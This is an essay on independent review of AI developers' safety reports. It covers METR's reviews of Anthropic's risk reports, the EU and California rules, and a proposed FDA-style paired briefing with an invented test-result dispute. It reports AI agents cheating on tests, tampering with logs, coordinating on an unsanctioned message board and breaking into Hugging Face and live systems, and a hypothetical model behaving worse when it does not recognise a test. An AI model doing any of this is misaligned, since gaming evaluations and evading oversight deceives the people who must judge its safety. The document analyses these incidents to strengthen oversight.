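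Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 again put the risk at very low but not negligible. METR sent Anthropic a draft review two weeks after receiving the report, and Anthropic revised the report within a week. This time METR published two reviews, one for each version of the report. METR (2026) recommended reading the first, which covers the report as originally submitted. The second lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones, so readers can see what the exchange changed.

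In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems with the analysis behind it. METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests. METR knew of misbehavior that those tests had missed. For instance, the model had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one of METR's sets of long programming tasks. These incidents were minor, but they suggested that there might be others.

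Its second major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR examined that survey more closely in a review of another Anthropic document, the February *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, including AI research.

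The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was 1% would have given the same answer.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, so METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR dropped this objection from a second version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

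METR also accepted the conclusion about automated research, but based on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR called the report's evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been public for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. In the sabotage review, too, METR said that a few uneventful weeks of public use had made it more confident.

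This matters for using such reviews to decide on a release, because a new model has no record of public use. A reviewer with the same report before release would have had to ask for more evidence or disagree. METR said it would probably have asked for much more evidence.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the models the company had on July 15. One of them, "Model 2", was for internal use only and somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report also contains a review by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

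METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report, with very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

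For the section on automated research, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, conducting about fifteen staff interviews and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for this risk. This disagreement is more useful than another complaint about the analysis, because a company's policy can impose duties once a threshold is crossed.

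The public and private versions of Anthropic's report also differed in emphasis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was consistent with the estimate but left out how close it was to two and how unsure the company was.

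Outsiders can check little of this themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the review, that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

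The five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report had been much smaller, and METR said they had little influence on its conclusions. Better access seems to have made the problem worse, since a reviewer who sees more trade secrets has more that it cannot publish. The FDA, by contrast, normally publishes the data summaries that its panels debate.

A critic without special access can still find weak points. The blogger thezvi questioned Anthropic's confidence that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving model in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and models had broken into real systems in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to search its records.

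### New terms for reviewers

Anthropic changed its arrangement with evaluators in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also listed what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

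Giving up the veto is an improvement, because Anthropic could have used it to block an unfavorable review. Nothing in the published reviews suggests that Anthropic used the veto to change a conclusion, but readers would not know about a review it had blocked. The company still chooses who gets access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to be tactful. METR's criticism of the employee survey suggests that METR has not held back much so far.

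### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the agents had acted on their own to steal solutions to the test. METR then investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and published its own account in August.

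Greenblatt (2026) reported more elaborate cheating in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Within four hours, the agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and even tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, used an unsanctioned message board. Their main motive for the break-in seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

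Both accounts describe agents trying to cheat, but the difference between them affects how to prevent another attack. Restricting access to the answers would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scoring system.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of the report's opening. They focused mostly on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so they had less chance to find out whether the trouble started earlier or continued afterward. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that, apart from what it noted in the text, no redaction removed anything important to its conclusions.

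### Outside testers in system cards

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Some cards include a section on tests run by outsiders. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has one by METR, which assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR (2026) explained that it drafted the section under an unpaid agreement, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final wording.

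METR did this work before deployment, when a warning could still affect the release, but the work was fairly limited. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. The section is therefore closer to an outside review of Anthropic's evidence than to an independent set of results.

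METR's quick test of Mythos 5 in June did not establish the limit of the model's abilities because the tasks were too easy. METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

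A government tester can also publish a finding itself, without needing space in the company's document. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests, a problem that appeared only after the model's release. Anthropic acknowledged the incident in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and said it was analyzing what had happened.

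METR has also written the main document itself. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start operating without permission. The four companies took part voluntarily. An evaluator that writes first can choose the question instead of mostly working through the developer's claims, as a reviewer has to.

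### How the cases compare

| | Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews | OpenAI's and METR's accounts of the Hugging Face attack | METR's section in the Mythos 5.1 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose and paid the reviewer? | Anthropic invited METR, which took no payment for its 2026 work inside the company | OpenAI gave METR access, and METR contracted the Redwood investigator | Anthropic and METR had an unpaid agreement |
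| Did both sides answer the same question? | Yes, often claim by claim | Partly, since METR concentrated on the agents' behavior and motives | Only on the model's ability to do AI research |
| Could the developer edit the review? | It could redact the reviews and veto at least three of them | It could redact | It could edit, but METR approved the final text |
| Was the review public? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the developer's document |
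| Did a named decision-maker read both before deciding? | No, the models were already in use | No, there was no deployment decision | Possibly, because METR finished before release |

The risk reports are the closest match to the FDA's briefing documents, because the developer and the independent reviewer address the same claims at length. They come too late to affect the release of the models they cover, though they can influence safeguards and later models. METR wrote its section of the system card in time for the release decision, but the section was short and METR had little evidence of its own.

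### What the rules require

No law in the European Union or California requires a developer to publish an independent review of its safety case before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce serious risks. Developers may do the testing themselves. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

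Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the developer searches for a suitable evaluator and cannot find one. The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model, along with any available reports from the outside evaluators. The office may therefore receive both accounts, but the public may get only a summary of the developer's, and the developer does not need the office's approval to release the model.

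California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarize their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by reporting that. Developers that redact a document must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years.

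Companies also make their own promises. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can ask for an external review of a report but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway, under its own agreement with Anthropic. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised outside testing of dangerous capabilities only if it judged that a deployment warranted the testing and a suitable test was available.

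Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic. The pledge does not require the companies to wait for their approval.

Other ideas are still proposals. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR argued that independent researchers should ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them.

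## Could a briefing pair work for decisions to deploy AI models?

METR reviews Anthropic's reports by invitation, whereas an FDA sponsor must give the agency its evidence and cannot sell the product until the agency decides. Paired briefings on AI deployment would need substitutes for several such conditions, some much easier to provide than others.

### Which of the FDA's conditions hold for AI?

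| Condition | FDA briefing documents | AI models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to submit data | The sponsor must file its trial results | Large developers must publish summaries in California, and the European Commission can request more |
| Penalties for false statements | Lying to a federal agency is a crime | California and the EU can impose fines |
| Reanalysis of raw data | The review team has records on individual patients | Private evaluators see what the developer shows them |
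| Approval standard | Substantial evidence of effectiveness, and benefits that outweigh the risks | None |
| A reviewer the company cannot dismiss | FDA staff | The European Commission, but no private evaluator |
| Readers with no stake | An outside panel | No panel |
| Time | 55 business days from notice to meeting | The developer sets the schedule |

California's disclosure requirement is a weak substitute for an FDA application. SB 53 requires developers to disclose risk summaries "before, or concurrently with" the release of a new frontier model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer can therefore comply without anyone outside the company reading the summaries before release, and a summary would give a reviewer no data to reanalyze.

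SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Legislators reduced it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

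The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* lists grounds that include refusing access to a model and answering a request with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". Including incomplete answers matters because a developer can mislead readers through omissions even if every sentence it publishes is true.

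Fines may have less effect than the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong reason to comply because they cannot sell without approval, whereas rich technology companies can budget for fines.

A pending lawsuit suggests what a second author with access to the records could add. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled and endangered the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegations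 are accurate, OpenAI publicly disclosed at most about a third of the incidents, though it may have had reasons for counting differently.

AI evaluators can check results by repeating tests more easily than FDA reviewers can. Repeating a drug trial takes new patients and often years, but an evaluator with access to the model and enough computing power can repeat a test within days and change its conditions to see whether the result holds.

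The lack of a standard is a more serious problem. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. FDA panels also make judgments that no test can settle, but usually after a trial that measured the outcome in question. A briefing pair for an AI model would work better if it started with a narrower question, such as whether the model has crossed a threshold in the developer's own policy.

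Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that a developer's document is weak on its own. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in September, as quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026). He now wants a law requiring every frontier developer to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Under such a law, a developer could not shut evaluators out but could still pick a lenient one. To prevent this, a government office could assign the evaluators and pay them from fees on developers, much as fees on drug companies help pay for FDA reviews.

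Readers with no stake in the decision would be easier to find, since a developer could convene a panel without any new law. But many people who understand these models have worked for the companies that build them or hope to, so whoever convened the panel would have to check members for conflicts of interest, as the FDA does.

There may also be enough time. The FDA's 55 business days are 77 calendar days, which is within the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes developers should perhaps wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. His waiting period would restrict research inside the company, not sales, but both sides could write their documents during it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that Anthropic has so far committed only to trying a 14-day wait. Even 14 days would allow a short second document, since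 METR once drafted a review of an Anthropic report in two weeks.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine across the country after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. A year later, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety to the FDA before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) uses this history to argue that AI developers, who in 2024 could decide for themselves whether to test a model first, should also need approval to release one.

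The proposal takes most of its details from US aircraft certification. A developer would need permission to train a very large model. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. A model that passed would get a card stating the conditions under which the developer could deploy it. This process would create a standard for one model at a time. But *Certified Safe* includes writing the requirements and designing reliable experiments among its five main challenges, and both are still largely unsolved.

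According to a compilation by the AI Now Institute, Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed government licenses for frontier models and cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents backed advance approval for certain AI systems.

By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own plans. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found OpenAI's plan far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments.

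The Trump administration also considered requiring approval. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* recounts that Kevin Hassett, its top economic adviser, said it might allow the release of advanced models only after they had been "proven safe". The White House then played down the remark, and in June the administration set up voluntary evaluations instead. But when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government imposed export controls, and Anthropic shut the models down for weeks.

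In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argued that the government's controls might be worse than an FDA for AI. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, opposes advance approval. But he pointed out that a formal process at least has to give public reasons and allow appeals, while the government had justified its controls with verbal evidence and no expert report. So even an opponent of advance approval can see the value of making both sides put their case in writing.

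Amodei (2026) published his latest proposals on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of development. The government could block a model's release or a company's internal use of it if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

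*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and that the approach would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

A size threshold addresses much of this. Anthropic's June framework would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. But this would exempt smaller companies, whose models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. *Certified Safe* also expresses doubt that computing power alone is a good way to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

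Other critics object to Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. A briefing pair would help with this objection only if Anthropic did not control who wrote the second document or what question the documents addressed.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks prefers product liability to approval. Amodei wants both, according to a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability could make a briefing pair more influential, because a company that released a model over a written objection might have to explain that decision to a jury. But it could also discourage companies from inviting written objections, so a purely voluntary system might not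 last.

A briefing pair does not require approval power, since FDA panels only advise. The pair could inform a company's own deployment decision now, and a regulator's later if Congress creates one. VandeHei and Allen reported that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing AI development.

### What would the pair look like?

The FDA's experience supports a document with shared facts and separate positions, written on a fixed schedule. One version would take 40 business days:

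1. Days 1 to 10: The developer and the evaluator agree on one question and a statement of facts, and list any facts they dispute.
2. Days 11 to 15: The developer writes its position on each issue.
3. Days 16 to 25: The evaluator adds its own position under each of the developer's.
4. Days 26 to 35: A panel of outside readers studies the document, questions both sides and gives its advice.
5. Days 36 to 40: A named decision-maker answers each issue in writing and announces the decision.

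This takes eight weeks, or 56 calendar days, so it would fit within the shortest waiting period Amodei suggests.

The question should not change after day 10. A late change, like the one before the camizestrant vote, can make parts of both briefing documents irrelevant.

The rule against exchanging drafts could leave errors uncorrected. METR's comments on drafts led Anthropic to correct mistakes, but the aducanumab case shows that exchanging drafts can also blur who wrote what. Having the developer and evaluator settle the facts first would keep most of the benefit. If the evaluator finds an error in the developer's figures, the two can correct it by day 10 and publish a record of the correction. The developer then finishes its text before the evaluator sees it, and neither can edit the other's text.

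The developer and the evaluator should both record dissent under the issue it concerns, not in an appendix. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, according to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite. A panel should know if the people who tested a model disagree with the company's conclusion. Some employees would speak only anonymously, so the evaluator could collect their views.

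At first, a company executive would make the decision. An executive with a stake in the release is a poor judge of it, but a written answer at least lets people check later which arguments the company rejected and why. Westover worries that regulators could treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. If a government agency made the decision, written answers would also make such favoritism easier to spot, because readers could compare how the agency answered the same objection in two cases.

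The pair could still become a formality. Westover expects that weak methods and commercial pressure would let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". To reduce this risk, the evaluator should be free to conclude that the evidence supports neither side, and readers should not treat that conclusion as agreement. Lifland accepts that disputed judgments are unavoidable for now, but thinks it is better for the government to be able to block a model than to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

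### An invented dispute over test results

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to release a model that carries out tasks on a user's computer. In 10,000 test runs, the model took an unauthorized action three times, for example by using a password it had found in a file. The developer reports a rate of 0.03%.

The evaluator counts only the 2,000 runs in which the model showed no sign of recognizing that it was in a test. All three unauthorized actions happened in those runs, so the evaluator reports a rate of 0.15%, five times as high. Their entry in the document might look like this:

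| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Shared facts | There were 10,000 runs. The model mentioned being tested in 8,000 of them. It took three unauthorized actions, all in the other 2,000. |
| Developer's position | The rate is 0.03%. What the model writes is an unreliable sign of whether it has recognized a test, so the runs should stay together. |
| Evaluator's position | The rate is 0.15%. Users will give the model real tasks, so its behavior when it does not suspect a test is the better guide. |
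| Dissent | One member of the evaluator's team thinks three cases are too few to support either rate. |
| What would help | More runs that the model does not recognize as tests. |

A panel member who read only the developer's document would probably not learn that all three cases came from a fifth of the runs. If recognizing a test didn't affect the model's behavior, each case would have had a 20% chance of falling in that fifth. The chance that all three did would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, which supports the evaluator.

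However, the calculation is valid only if the evaluator chose this way of dividing the runs before seeing where the three cases were. Someone who tried a dozen divisions could easily find one that put all three together by luck. A panel member should ask when the evaluator chose the division, and whether the 2,000 runs involved longer tasks, which would have given the model more opportunities to do something unauthorized.

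The developer's objection could make the model look less safe. Suppose the model recognized half of the 2,000 runs as tests without saying so, and behaved well in them for that reason. Its rate in the remaining 1,000 would be 0.3%, twice the evaluator's figure.

The difference would matter after release. If users gave the model a million tasks a day, a 0.03% rate would mean 300 unauthorized actions a day, and a 0.15% rate would mean 1,500. Whether either number is acceptable depends on how much harm each action could do, which should have its own entry.

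More testing could narrow the dispute. In 10,000 new runs without signs of recognition, the developer's rate would produce about three unauthorized actions and the evaluator's about 15. If the panel took eight or more unauthorized actions as support for the evaluator, it would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whichever of the two rates was correct. If the model showed signs of recognition as often as before, getting those 10,000 runs would take 50,000 attempts. The decision-maker could order the extra testing, or release the model with tighter limits on what it can access, but would have to state in writing which rate the decision assumed.

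### Secrecy, delay and cost

Some of the best evidence about an AI model is hard to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's findings showed. Details of a test could help someone build a weapon or help a competitor train its next model. SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

The FDA handled a similar problem by letting a panel see more than the public does. AI panel members could read the full document under a confidentiality agreement, while the public got a version that stated what kind of evidence was missing and which side that evidence favored. The evaluator should write that statement, since the developer has a reason to make the gaps sound minor. This arrangement would protect the decision better than it would protect public trust, because outsiders would still have to trust the panel's account of evidence they could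 not see.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues against delay. Europeans had the heart drug propranolol three years before the FDA approved it in 1968, and the agency took another ten years to approve it for high blood pressure and chest pain. The article cites estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It also notes that many AI models last only 10 to 15 months. The FDA's 55 business days would take 17% to 25% of that time, and the 40-day schedule above would take 12% to 18%.

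An embedded evaluator could shorten the wait by starting to establish the facts while the developer is still testing the model. Reserving the process for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors would also reduce delays. But a useful review before release will sometimes delay a beneficial product, and the document should include what users would lose by waiting. The developer can write that part, as a sponsor describes the patients who need its drug.

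Some people think eight weeks is too short. Lifland's team projects that even a 60- to 90-day waiting period for every model improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Briefing pairs are meant to inform decisions, so they are a poor tool for anyone whose main aim is to slow AI down.

METR's recent work inside Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which gives a rough idea of the cost. Even at $1 million per person per year, that would be about $530,000, or roughly 0.05% of a $1 billion research budget. The developer's staff would also have to spend time on it. A large company could easily pay for this, but a startup with ten employees might not be able to, so Sacks's objection is a good argument for exempting small companies.

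Finding the evaluators may be harder than paying them. METR spent 28 person-weeks reviewing only one kind of risk, and Anthropic's framework lists four. If four companies each released five major models a year and every risk took as long to review, the work would require about 45 full-time evaluators. They would need to be skilled enough to challenge the companies' researchers and willing to work for less than those companies pay.

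Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access. Until there are more evaluators, it would make sense to use the full process only for the few releases that raise new risks.

### Models that change and models used inside the company

A developer can retrain a model, give it new tools or loosen its safeguards within weeks of release, whereas a drug stays the same substance after approval. Anthropic, for instance, brought back Fable with added restrictions on what the model could do. SB 53 requires a new disclosure for a "substantially modified" model but lets each large developer decide what counts as substantial.

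A briefing pair should describe a particular version of the model, along with its safeguards and uses, and list the changes that would require an update. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* has a similar purpose. For a small change, the evaluator could add a page. If the developer let a model spend money when it had previously only answered questions, the two sides would have to start again, much as a sponsor files a supplement to sell a drug for a new use.

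Internal use is a bigger problem for the FDA comparison. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a document prepared for a product release would have come too late to prevent it. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to others, so it does not cover internal use. Large developers must send California's emergency services office summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, but the summaries are confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, according to the Assembly analysis.

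The paired briefings could be written earlier, before a developer first lets a new model act on its internal systems. Amodei has proposed similar timing for risk assessments, which he wants each time a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. The two sides would know less about the model's abilities at that stage, but they could still debate whether the test environment isolates the model and who would notice if it escaped. California alleges these kinds of failure at OpenAI.

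Even this would leave out some risks. Westover points out that thieves could steal a company's research methods and build a dangerous model elsewhere, whatever the company decides to deploy. The document could include a separate entry for a dispute about security, but a decision about one model is a poor time to settle how well a company protects all its confidential information.

### Briefs written by AI

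Both sides would probably use AI to prepare their documents. Even if people wrote every word, nobody could quickly read the logs of 10,000 test runs. In the invented case, an AI model would probably have sorted the logs by whether they showed signs of recognition. Regulators have the same reason to use AI. In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI tool that helps its staff read, write and summarize documents.

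AI drafting would make a second document cheaper and faster to produce, which would help with the shortage of evaluators. It would also make long documents easier to produce, so the page limit in the FDA's combined format would matter more. AI drafting would create two new problems for readers as well.

The two sides' models might miss the same flaws. Researchers could test for this before relying on the models by planting 100 flaws in a set of records. Suppose each model finds 80. If the models make their mistakes independently, both will miss about four of the same flaws. If both miss 15 of the same flaws, the second model has found only five that the first did not, and the evaluator should use a different model or have people do more of the work.

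If a developer uses Claude to help write the case for releasing a new version of Claude, a flaw in the values of both versions could affect both the behavior under review and the description of it. An evaluator who uses the same model has the same problem. The evaluator should therefore draft with another company's model, or without AI, and people on its team should list the issues before any AI suggests them. This will not remove every shared blind spot, since models from different companies can learn from much of the same text.

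Readers should know which passages AI drafted and which person vouches for each one. A document with one model's text under both parties' names would be as misleading as the aducanumab document, in which FDA staff wrote part of Biogen's section. The person who vouches for a passage should be able to answer the panel's questions without asking the model what the text meant.

### A trial with a planted flaw

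AI developers and evaluators could test whether a second document helps readers before they build a system that depends on it. The test would not require a real release decision or a new law.

Researchers would prepare a realistic file on a model and plant a flaw in it, such as a safety rate that hides a difference between tests the model recognized as tests and those it didn't. They would then randomly assign readers to read the developer's document alone, a pair of separate documents, or a combined document. Each reader would recommend for or against release and list the most serious problems with the evidence.

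If 40% of readers catch the flaw with the developer's document alone and 60% catch it with a second account, a trial would need about 97 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% two-sided test. Three groups would need about 291 readers. Correcting for three comparisons would raise that to about 130 per group, or 390 in total.

The choice between two separate documents and a combined one would be harder to settle. If 60% of readers caught the flaw with one format and 70% with the other, detecting the difference would take about 356 readers per group. A first trial should therefore focus on whether a second account helps at all.

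The researchers should not tell the evaluators where the flaw is. If the second document always pointed it out, the trial would mainly show that people notice what they have just read. Several evaluators should work from the file independently, and readers should get the evaluators' documents even when those documents miss the flaw. The trial would then include cases in which two authors miss the same problem.

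Some files should contain no flaw, because a reader who objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In a few of these, the evaluator's document should raise a plausible but mistaken objection. If readers who saw two accounts caught more real flaws but also rejected many more sound models, the developer could fairly complain about the process.

Readers with one document should get as much time as those with both, and in some versions a longer document, so that any benefit does not come just from reading more. They should also resemble the people who would serve on a panel. Finding 291 specialists would be difficult, but a first round could use graduate students in machine learning. Paying 291 readers $100 an hour for three hours each would cost about $87,000, a small fraction of what METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would cost at the rate assumed above.
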